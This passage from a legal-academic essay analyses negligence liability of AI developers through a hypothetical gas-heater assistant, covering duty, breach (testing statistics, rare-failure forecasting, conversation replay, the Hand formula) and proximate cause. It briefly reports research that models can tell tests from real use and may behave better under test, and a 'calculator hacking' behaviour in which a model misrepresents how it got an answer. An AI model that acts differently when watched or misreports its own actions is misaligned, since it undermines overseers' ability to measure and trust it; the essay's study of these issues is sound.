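A developer can owe a duty of care even if it had no safer design to choose, just as a quarry that cannot blast rock without explosives still owes care to the people living nearby. For AI, there may be no design that is equally capable and more predictable, and Abungu accepts that developers often reject transparent designs because these would be less accurate or harder to scale up.

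A developer can reduce a model's unpredictability without reducing its opacity, or the reverse, though Abungu also treats the two as if they came together. A model is opaque if nobody can work out from its parameters why it gave an answer, and unpredictable if nobody knows beforehand what the answer will be. A developer could ask the heater question in fifty mixtures of languages, count the dangerous replies, and learn a good deal about what its model will do without understanding why.

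Abungu supports the claim that developers should not benefit from their choices with cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had made the facts hard to prove. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not tell which of them had shot him in the eye. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and lacked the warning sign the law required for pools without one. The same court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused their deaths.

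These cases support Abungu less than he suggests. The hunters and the motel had already done something wrong before the court shifted the burden, whereas a developer arguing about duty may have done nothing wrong. The cases better support helping the man prove factual cause after he has proved carelessness. A simpler argument for Abungu's view is that developers earn money from their models' ability to handle requests that nobody planned for, so it would be odd if they owed no care to the people who make such requests.

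Abungu proposes that judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In his example, a hospital agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies as a result. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody would have expected this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the patient's family would establish duty, and the developer would have to defend its testing and design to a jury.

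This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because a ruling on duty is supposed to guide other people's conduct, and a ruling about one scheduling error guides hardly anyone. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of the duty question because people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability under breach and proximate cause. That is a good answer, since a developer that could not reasonably have anticipated the danger could still win on either issue.

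A special rule for AI is harder to justify. A New Yorker injured by a drug's unexpected side effect would still face the fact-specific test, although the drug company, like an AI developer, chose to sell something whose effects it could not fully predict. A state that prefers broad categories could adopt section 7 for everyone.

Abungu's rule also has an awkward boundary. It applies only to agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The heater assistant only answered a question, so the rule would not cover the man. If the assistant had overridden the cut-out itself through the heater's app, the rule probably would cover him, even though the injury and the developer's knowledge would be the same.

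### The English view of general-purpose models

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees a model's many uses as a reason to doubt that its developer owes a duty of care. The Taskforce published its legal statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

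In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, one of the experts who supported the panel's drafters, summarises its conclusion that the developer of a general-purpose model is, in most circumstances, unlikely to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of it. However, Mandagere reports that such developers may owe a duty when a foreseeable use causes someone foreseeable harm.

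According to A&O Shearman, the panel's main reason is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer could have foreseen a particular one. The maker of scan-reading software, by contrast, knows what hospitals will do with it. A&O Shearman adds that English courts are very reluctant to find that a defendant owes a duty to an indeterminate class of people. They prefer to extend duties gradually, by analogy with decided cases.

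This reasoning suits rare uses much better than common ones. A developer can foresee that people will ask its model about their homes, however many other things they use it for. It could reasonably say it never expected anyone to connect the model to a home-made insulin pump. It could hardly say the same about household advice, especially if it licensed the model to an appliance firm knowing what the firm was building. So even on the panel's view, the man has a reasonable chance of establishing that the developer owed him a duty, and a better chance against the appliance firm.

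The words "insufficiently tested" are more troubling, because they could mean that a developer owes care to fewer people if it tests less. Whether they do depends on whose testing the panel meant. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which covers the panel's January 2026 draft, a developer is unlikely to owe a duty where people use its model for unforeseeable purposes and someone further down the supply chain has not tested it enough. On that reading, the appliance firm is the one that tested too little, and the developer gains nothing by neglecting its own tests. Mishcon de Reya found the panel's position largely unchanged in the final version.

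The summaries also differ on whether both conditions must be met. Bristows' account of the draft says the use must be unforeseeable and the testing inadequate, while Whittaker and A&O Shearman, describing the final statement, say "or" instead of "and". Suppose that gas advice was a foreseeable use and the appliance firm barely tested it. The developer might avoid a duty by pointing to the firm's poor testing if either condition is enough, but not if both are required. Requiring both fits better with the panel's acceptance that a developer may owe a duty for foreseeable uses.

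British courts have long considered whether someone between the maker and the consumer could have caught the problem. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a ginger-beer maker could owe care to a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her drink. Lord Atkin described the duty as covering products that reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way. The bottle was opaque, so the seller could not have seen a snail inside. The developer in the heater case could say that the appliance firm had every chance to inspect the assistant. The man could reply that the firm could only try sample questions, and that a reasonable number of them might never have revealed the weakness.

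Even if the panel did mean the developer's own testing, a developer could not count on avoiding a duty by refusing to test, because constructive knowledge (what it should have known) also counts. Robolawyer (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a company skips real-world testing of a factory robot, which then fails to recognise a wheelchair user. The panel thought the company would probably be negligent.

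That reply has a weakness, though, because the robot's maker plainly owes care to people in the factory, while the developer of a general-purpose model may deny any duty to investigate household uses. A court can deal with this by asking what any company in the business would know without a special investigation. Every company that sells a general-purpose model knows that people ask such models about their homes and their health. A developer could then plead ignorance only of obscure uses.

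A&O Shearman reports the panel's view that a company that builds applications may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. The firm finds this surprising, since it could discourage companies from fixing their products. But it also notes that withholding an update makes injury more likely and may breach a duty the company turns out to owe. A developer that cuts back on testing in the hope of owing no duty takes the same risk, and loses the evidence it would need to show it was careful.

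## What reasonable testing would have shown

Once a court accepts that the developer in the heater case owed the man a duty of care, the man has to show that the developer breached it. The developer can admit that some message was bound to produce dangerous advice eventually and still argue that the chance was too small to act on, or that finding this fault would have cost too much. Both arguments depend on figures, and an AI developer can get far better figures about its product than the defendants in the leading cases had about theirs.

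### When a careful person may ignore a small risk

*Bolton v Stone* (1951), a House of Lords decision, is the standard English authority for leaving a risk unaddressed. In August 1947 a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club hit a ball over the fence into a nearby road, where it struck Bessie Stone outside her house, almost 100 yards away. Two people who had belonged to the club for over 30 years said the hit was altogether exceptional. The top of the fence was about 17 feet above the pitch, and the evidence showed that balls had reached the road about six times in 38 years.

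Stone argued that a single ball in the road was enough to warn the club. The Lords accepted that the club could foresee another ball landing there and possibly hitting somebody, but held that the club had not been careless. For injury to count, Lord Porter required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it", because nobody could safely drive a car if a bare possibility were enough. The man in the heater case would lose for the same reason if he could prove only that language models sometimes go wrong.

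*Bolton* is still good law. The High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020, after a lower court had tried to distinguish it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021). But the result in *Bolton* may owe something to the circumstances of the case. *Six and out*, a 50-year retrospective on the case, points out that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance, and that the Lords stressed how odd the facts were.

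In 1966 the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held a defendant liable for a fire even though the risk had been very small. The case was *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* and usually date to 1967, when the law reports published it. A ship had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding ignited cotton debris caught in the oil, and the fire destroyed several boats.

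Lord Reid accepted that such oil would burn on water only in very exceptional circumstances. But he held that the ship's engineer ought to have known this could happen, and could easily have prevented it (quoted in e-lawresources' *The Wagon Mound No.2*). He thought a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The ship's operator had no such reason, since discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money.

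Under the two cases, a developer can leave a remote risk alone if removing it would be expensive, but not if it would be easy. If the developer already had a working check on gas advice but had not switched it on for this assistant, the man's case would look like *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. If the only remedy was to retrain the model, it would look more like *Bolton*.

The American torts scholar Richard Wright reads the cases more strictly. In *The refreshing SCC* (2008), he says that exposing someone to a substantial risk is negligent whatever it would cost to avoid, unless benefits to the people at risk justify it. Cost then matters only for risks that are real but small. On that reading, a developer that knew its assistant gave dangerous gas advice once in a hundred times could not defend itself by citing the price of a fix. If the rate were one in a hundred million, it probably could. A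 court therefore has to decide roughly how rare the failure was and how much the developer could have found out about that.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and people use it N times. The expected number of failures is Np. The chance that every use goes well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and people use the model a million times, the developer should expect one failure, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. With ten million uses, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

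The developer does not know p. It runs n tests and, at best, sees no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains what researchers can conclude from the same result in a medical trial. They find the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of n clean results in a row by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The answer is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is almost exactly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Drug researchers call this the rule of three.

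If a model passes 100,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 3 times in 100,000. That still allows 30,000 failures over a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but a jury that hears about 100,000 perfect tests may think they show much more than they do. To lower the upper limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

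Even this result depends on assumptions that AI testing often breaks. The tests have to be independent of each other, and ten thousand rewordings of one heater question are worth far fewer than ten thousand separate tests. They also have to resemble real use, in realistic proportions. A hundred thousand tidy questions in English would tell the developer little about messages like the man's. Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens: *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. (Independence matters less for the expected number of failures, which is Np whether or not failures come in clusters. The formula for the chance of at least one does need it.)

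A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its clean test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

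Developers can find very rare failures with far fewer tests if they target the kind of input that causes them instead of picking tests at random. Suppose mixed-language messages about gas make up one in 500,000 conversations, and the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 200 of them. The failure then occurs once in 100 million conversations, and by the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer tested only mixed-language messages about gas, it would need about 600 tests.

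Much of the argument about breach therefore depends on whether a careful company would have known what to test. The man can point to 2023 research showing that safety behaviour varied with the language of the question, and to the obvious danger of gas. The developer can reply that there are thousands of languages and hazards to combine, and that the man chose this pair after the accident. That reply would be strong for an obscure combination, but it is fairly weak for a widely spoken language and a well-known household danger.

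### Forecasting failures that the tests never produced

A developer can also learn something from tests in which nothing went wrong. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then dangerously. Ordinary testing records only whether one answer was bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated how close each question came to producing a bad answer, and used the closest ones to predict what would happen with many more questions. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works like this:

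1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model gives the bad answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of test questions that score at least as high. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a nearly straight line, and the researchers often found one.
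4. Extend the line to questions too rare to appear in the test set, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose that, among a thousand versions of the heater question, the model gives the dangerous answer to the worst version once in 5,000 attempts and to the tenth-worst once in 50,000. If the developer asked each version once, it would very probably get a thousand safe answers. But a line through those two points (the real method uses ten) predicts that the worst of 100,000 versions would get the dangerous answer about once in 200 attempts. The developer would therefore have a warning even if ordinary testing had produced no failures.

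The researchers tested their forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, with some forecasts off by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

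Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because the researchers could calculate it directly from the model. In a smaller-scale test, they sampled whole answers from a smaller model and looked for any that contained a key ingredient. The average error there was only about 1.5-fold. They also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed, because many small chances add up.

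In a heater case, the main weakness of this evidence would be that Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and their later questions from the same source. They did not study what happens when real users ask different things from the testers, which is the man's situation. They also did not make predictions for question sets more than a thousand times larger than the test set. The forecasts are good enough to give a developer reason to look harder, but they would be weak support for an expert's estimate to a jury of how many people would be hurt.

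Step 1 takes a lot of compute if the developer has to ask each question many thousands of times, but researchers found ways to reduce this in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a deliberately unsafe copy of the model that often gives the bad answer, then weighting each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The copy may fail in different ways from the original, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become wildly unstable if the copy seldom fails in a way that the original does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building a copy by sampling from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

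As these methods get cheaper, the developer's constructive knowledge grows. The development-risk defence in European product law also depends on what science could reveal at the time. A developer that released a model in 2024 could not have tested it then with a method from 2026, but if it was still selling the model in 2026, it would find it harder to explain why it never ran the newer test.

### Replaying real conversations

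Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested an approach that deals more directly with the difference between tests and real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. Then they had the new model write the next reply and used another model to count the bad replies. The rate of bad replies serves as a forecast of the new model's rate in real use, which the developer can check after release.

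The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within two to five times the true rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

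Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, many of which they think they can fix.

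On average, replay did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. This result is less impressive but may be more useful to a court, because it means that the best evidence of what a developer should have expected is sometimes its own record of what the last model did, which is easy to consult. Replay did better on most of the rates that changed substantially.

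The study also left out conversations with file attachments and all those that came through the interface other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. If the heater assistant's developer had copied the method exactly, it would have examined none of the appliance firm's conversations. Replay, like any other test, can also miss rare failures. The researchers note that a million replayed conversations are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million, and by the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

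With access to the right version of the model, the man's own expert could use public conversations to estimate how often it gave dangerous household advice. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The developer might object that the sample was old, but it could support that objection convincingly only by producing better data of its own.

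### Whether other developers' habits settle the matter

The developer may argue that it tested as much as its competitors did, which American courts treat as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The best-known authority is a 1932 federal appeals court decision, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges up the US east coast when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the night before, but the tugs did not receive it because their only radios belonged to the crews and were not working.

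Only one company supplied its tugs with radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a reliable set cost little and gave great protection. He wrote that an industry's practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. The fact that some operators had adopted radio also hurt the tugs' owner, because the court could say that they were right and the rest too slow.

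One of the later cases that Go Syfert lists, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), is closer to AI testing. Eye doctors had not given a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma, which is rare at that age. The profession did not routinely test people so young, but Washington's supreme court still held the doctors negligent. A developer that skips a cheap test for a rare but serious failure is in a similar position, though few courts have been willing to overrule a medical custom in this way.

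Rane points out that the average person sometimes texts while driving, but the reasonable person does not. Similarly, a jury could learn from a survey of AI companies what the average developer does, but not necessarily what a reasonable one would do. The survey would still be of some help, because a fault that every well-funded competitor missed was probably hard to find. But companies under pressure to release models quickly may also all neglect the same tests.

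In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the tug case to argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force in the United States. A claimant could show a jury that the developer ignored this guidance, but "legal force" is too strong because the jury could find that ignoring it was reasonable, or that a developer who followed all of it had still tested too little.

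The tug case also suggests how courts might come to expect developers to use replay. Now that OpenAI has published the method, a claimant can ask why another large developer with millions of stored conversations did not use it. A new company with no earlier model has no conversations of its own to replay, and could fairly argue that public conversations were a poor substitute. For a model released before the study came out in July 2026, the claimant would have to show that a careful developer would have thought of replay without it.

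Refusing to test at all is much harder to defend. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer’s Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, which had dismissed testing as a "complete waste of time". The court held that a jury could find wilful disregard for safety, which exposed the company to punitive damages, meant to punish it. The court held this partly because the jury could also have found that the company already knew of the danger, so the case does not establish that a company with no hint of a problem must look for one, but a company that sells advice about gas to the public does have a hint.

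### Putting a price on the fix

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) later set out a formula for deciding how much care is enough. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor during the war, drifted into a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been on board, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped the water out. Under Hand's formula, failing to take precautions is careless if the burden of taking them (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). He decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and reduced the owner's damages.

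The formula can be applied to an imaginary year of the heater assistant's model:

- People have 10 billion conversations with it.
- It gives dangerous advice once in 100 million conversations, which makes 100 failures.
- One failure in 20 injures someone, which makes five injuries.
- Each injury costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $10 million.

If a fix would cost $5 million a year and prevent all of these injuries, a developer that knew the figures and did nothing would be careless. If the fix would stop only 40% of the failures, it would save $4 million, less than it costs, and the developer could reasonably decline it. The relevant comparison is between a precaution's cost and the harm it would prevent. Economists now apply the Hand formula in roughly this way, though Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test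 was somewhat different.

B should include the harm the fix does to other users. Suppose the fix makes the model wrongly refuse one harmless request in 10,000, or a million requests a year. If each refusal wastes $2 of the user's time, B rises to $7 million and the fix is still worth making. If each costs $6, B is $11 million and the developer may leave the model alone. Some refusals could also injure people, such as when someone who smells gas asks what to do and the assistant won't answer. The developer should count those injuries against the fix, but it would have to show that it had measured them, because any company can say after an accident that more caution would have inconvenienced its customers.

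B should also include the cost of finding the fault. At one cent per conversation, 300 million random tests would cost $3 million and bring the total for testing and fixing to $8 million, still below the expected harm. At two cents, the total would be $11 million. But it would be unfair to charge the whole search to one fault, since the same tests could reveal hundreds of others. The 600 targeted tests would cost a few dollars, so if the man can show that a careful company would have run them, the cost of finding the fault becomes negligible.

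Real estimates would be less exact than these sums. If a forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, $10 million of expected harm could be anything from $1 million to $100 million, and a $5 million fix could cost far more than the harm or far less. Even an error of two to five times could change whether the fix is worthwhile. Such forecasts settle the question only when the fix costs far less or far more than the expected harm. Jurors in ordinary negligence cases rarely see the formula, and many would dislike a company that had put a price on injuries and decided to accept them.

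### One user or all of them

The developer can make the same risk look negligible by counting it per conversation. Five expected injuries in 10 billion conversations is a risk of one in two billion per conversation, which no sensible person would change their behaviour to avoid. A reasonable person would count the risk across all users, where the chance of at least one injury during the year is about 99%.

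Hand's formula works with any unit, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same one. Per conversation, the expected harm is a tenth of a cent and the fix costs a twentieth of a cent, so the fix is still worth making. The developer would be cheating if it compared the whole $5 million with the risk to a single user.

In England, the unit used to measure risk could decide the case, because *Bolton* requires a defendant to act only if harm is sufficiently probable. A one-in-two-billion risk looks like one a reasonable person may ignore, while five injuries a year look like a certainty. Lord Porter did not have to choose a unit, since the club had only one ground and he could count every ball that had left it.

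A company running 10,000 grounds like Cheetham's would have known that about 1,600 balls a year were landing in roads. That knowledge alone would not make it careless, because it would also have had to pay for 10,000 higher fences, and protecting each passer-by would cost the same as before. An AI developer, by contrast, can often fix a fault once for every user. The cost of the fix stays roughly the same while the harm it prevents grows with the number of conversations. Courts should therefore count the risk across all users when the precaution would protect all of them.

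A small developer might therefore owe less than a large one for the same fault. With 100 million conversations a year instead of 10 billion, the expected harm falls to $100,000, and the small company need not spend $5 million to prevent it. Someone it injures could not recover in negligence, even though a person with the same injury could recover from its larger competitor. That seems hard on the victim, but it follows from basing liability on carelessness. The small company could still be liable if it had a cheaper precaution available, such as refusing to answer questions about overriding safety devices.

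A developer can be in breach even if it could not have predicted the particular message that led to harm or when it would arrive. If counting across users leads a company to expect five injuries a year, it can decide whether to prevent them without knowing who will be hurt or what they will type. But the forecast has to cover a class of failure narrow enough to act on. An estimate for dangerous advice about gas, for example, would suggest checking the model's answers about gas, which could work whatever language the question was in.

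The developer's position is stronger if nobody had thought to count the failure. Williams and colleagues try to address this by having software search the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour before they decide which ones to count. They found that the search would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is only one fairly common behaviour, and they identified it with hindsight. If such a search would have missed failures like the heater one, the developer could not have known their rate, and the man would have to show that some cheap, general precaution was worth taking anyway.

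## How broadly the harm must be described

Suppose the man in the heater case proves that a careful developer would have run a few hundred tests on mixed-language questions about gas, and that this developer ran none. He must still prove proximate cause, and the two sides will describe the accident differently. He will say that the assistant gave him dangerous advice about a gas heater and carbon monoxide poisoned him. The developer will say that a garbled message in two languages, followed by forty lines of error log, led its model to omit a warning it had given in every test. Both descriptions are accurate, but most people would call only the first foreseeable.

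Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and developers to focus on the exact chain of events. In one of his examples, an AI agent that controls household devices turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire. The resident's lawyers would call this a house fire started by a faulty controller. The developer's lawyers would list the readings and decisions that led to the stove command. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case, as Law360 summarises it, also describes the harm narrowly. It addresses whether the company could have known what the gunman planned, rather than whether it could have known that some user would want help with a shooting.

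Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. Courts have therefore tried to distinguish the kind of harm from the way it came about and its extent. Usually only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. This rule helps claimants considerably, but it doesn't settle what counts as a kind of harm.

### Oil on water and a lamp in a manhole

The English rule comes from *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, the Privy Council's 1961 decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*. The case arose from the same oil spill in Sydney Harbour as the later *Wagon Mound (No 2)*. The owner of a fire-damaged dock sued the ship's operator. The trial judge found that the operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The dock company had itself insisted at trial that the spill must have been petrol, because it had caught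 fire.

Under the law at the time, the operator would still have had to pay. In *Polemis* (1921), stevedores carelessly knocked a board into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected the spark, but the Court of Appeal held the ship's charterers liable because the fire resulted directly from the carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule. It required damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and on the trial judge's finding, damage by fire was not of that kind.

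The oil had also congealed on the company's slipways, causing minor and much more predictable damage. The Privy Council held that foreseeable damage of one kind does not make a defendant liable for unforeseeable damage of another. Viscount Simonds imagined two people who suffer the same unforeseeable damage, one of whom also suffers some foreseeable damage. It would be hard to defend a law that compensated the unforeseeable damage only for the person who had also suffered foreseeable damage. An AI developer could use this reasoning against a claimant who proves that a model foreseeably wasted his money and then seeks compensation for an unforeseeable bodily injury.

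In the second case, the Privy Council held the operator liable for the same fire because different evidence showed that the ship's engineer should have known of the risk. Lord Reid noted that the dock company had been in an awkward position in the first case because its own men had been welding near the oil. If the engineer should have foreseen a fire, the company's manager probably should have too. Whether a kind of harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends partly on what the claimant is willing and able to prove.

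In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered a case in which a foreseeable kind of harm, burns, came about in an unforeseeable way, through an explosion. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent during a tea break, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, explored the hole with one of the lamps. After they climbed out, the younger boy knocked the lamp in. Some of the paraffin turned to vapour, and the lamp's flame ignited it, causing an explosion. The boy fell into the hole and suffered severe burns.

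The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to cause an explosion, so the Scottish courts dismissed the boy's claim. In the House of Lords, the defence accepted that a minor burn was foreseeable. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 article in the *Sydney Law Review*, the defence's lawyer argued that a thirty-foot flame differed in kind from anything one would expect from a small naked flame.

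All five judges disagreed. Lord Reid reasoned that boys who entered the tent would probably take a lamp, and that a broken lamp could easily burn one of them. The burns were worse than anyone would have expected, but a defendant is liable even when the extent of the damage is much greater than was foreseeable. (Courts apply a similar rule to unusually fragile victims.) The lamp also caused the burns in an unforeseeable way, by exploding, but Lord Reid held that this was no defence because the lamp was a "known source of danger".

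Lord Jenkins pointed out that the opposite rule would, strangely, let a boy recover if he spilled the lamp on himself and set his clothes alight, but not if the lamp exploded in his face. Lord Guest went further and reframed the question as whether anyone could have foreseen paraffin catching fire outside the lamp. He treated the explosion as one way for that to happen. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to demand "too great precision" from a claimant, because accidents can happen in countless ways.

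*Hughes* strongly favors the man in the heater case. Carbon monoxide poisoning is the kind of harm, his three weeks in hospital are its extent, and the Portuguese, the typing errors and the log are part of how it happened. Bad advice about a gas heater is a known source of danger, even if this model gave it for a reason nobody could have guessed.

Lord Reid did recognise a limit. In an earlier Scottish case, *Muir v Glasgow Corporation* (1943), a man carrying an urn of hot tea through a shop let it slip, and the tea scalded some children. Lord Reid agreed that if the ceiling had fallen on the urn, nobody could have blamed the shop's manageress merely for failing to move the children out of the way. Similarly, the developer would not have to pay if a lorry had crashed through the wall while the man was kneeling at his heater, even though he was there because of the assistant's advice.

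An AI developer might also borrow an argument from *Muir*. Nobody ever found out why the urn slipped, and Lord Romer said that without knowing this, a court could not decide whether the manageress should have foreseen the risk. The developer could likewise argue that its model's omission of the warning can't be called foreseeable because nobody can explain it. But the man can prove what the assistant told him, what he did next and how the gas reached him. Only the computation inside the model is unexplained, and after *Hughes* he doesn't need to show that anyone could have foreseen that. He must still prove that the developer's carelessness caused the bad advice.

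### When a strange mechanism changes the kind of harm

Courts have sometimes failed to separate the kind of harm from the way it happened. Just over ten years after *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, the law lecturer Merrills observed that some later judgments seemed to have brought back refinements that the decision was supposed to remove. Nine months after *Hughes*, judges reached a result that is difficult to reconcile with it.

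In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 1963), a factory worker knocked a loose asbestos-cement cover into a cauldron of molten chemicals at about 800°C. It splashed nobody, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned another worker standing nearby. Later experiments showed that extreme heat made the asbestos cement release water, which turned to steam and threw out the liquid, a reaction nobody in the industry had known about.

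The injured worker argued that the factory should have guarded against splashes and that an eruption was only a more dramatic splash, since hot liquid would have burned him either way. The court ruled against him, treating the eruption as a different event from the foreseeable splash. Lord Pearce, who had called the explosion in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", also heard this case and refused to describe the eruption that way.

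Both victims suffered burns, so the difference is better explained by what people knew about the source of the danger. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could start a fire, and a fire burned the boy. The factory knew that something dropped into the cauldron could cause a splash, but the eruption came from a property of the cover that nobody had discovered. On that reading, *Doughty* protects a defendant only until somebody discovers the danger. A factory that kept using the same covers after reading about the experiments could not have relied on the decision.

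The American case *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949) involved an even odder mechanism. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room where a gas heater had an open flame. A rat with petrol-soaked fur ran out of one of the machines and caught fire at the heater. It ran back to the machine and caused an explosion that killed him. Mississippi's supreme court upheld the award against his employer. Although the rat's role was extraordinary, anyone should fear an explosion when there is petrol vapour near a flame.

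A developer might use *Doughty* in a case involving the anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins made public in February 2023. Suppose that, before then, such a token appeared in a medical question and made a model recommend ten times the right dose. If the developer's carelessness was letting the model give doses without any check, the token resembles the rat, since a wrong dose was the obvious danger. If its only carelessness was leaving an outdated table of doses in the training data, and the table did not contribute to the overdose, the claim would fail before a court reached proximate cause. *Doughty* would help the developer most in a case between these two, where the developer's carelessness contributed to the injury but only through an effect nobody had discovered.

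### The risk that made the conduct careless

Section 29 of the third Restatement of Torts gives American courts a more direct way to choose a description of the harm. It limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", a limit it calls "scope of liability" instead of proximate cause. In a negligence case, the jury lists the dangers that led it to find the defendant careless, which are those a reasonable person would have guarded against, and asks whether the injury came from one of them.

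The Restatement's best-known illustration is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. She drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because it might go off. The toe broke because the gun was heavy, and an unloaded gun would have broken it just as easily, so the hunter is not liable for that injury. If the gun had gone off when it hit the floor and shot someone, he would be liable however strangely it had fallen.

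Many American courts still ask whether the harm was foreseeable. The drafters of § 29 thought that in negligence cases this test would lead to much the same results as theirs, provided the court asked about the right kind of harm. The advantage of § 29 is that it tells the jury to look for that harm among the risks that made the conduct careless. Iowa's supreme court adopted the § 29 approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A storm had blown part of a dismantled trampoline from a garden onto a road, and a motorist swerved to avoid it. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the risk of such an accident was part of what made it careless to leave the trampoline unsecured.

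The gas-heater failure could go to a jury in at least four versions:

1. An AI model gave a bad answer, and someone was hurt.
2. A household assistant gave dangerous advice about a gas appliance, and someone who followed it suffered carbon monoxide poisoning.
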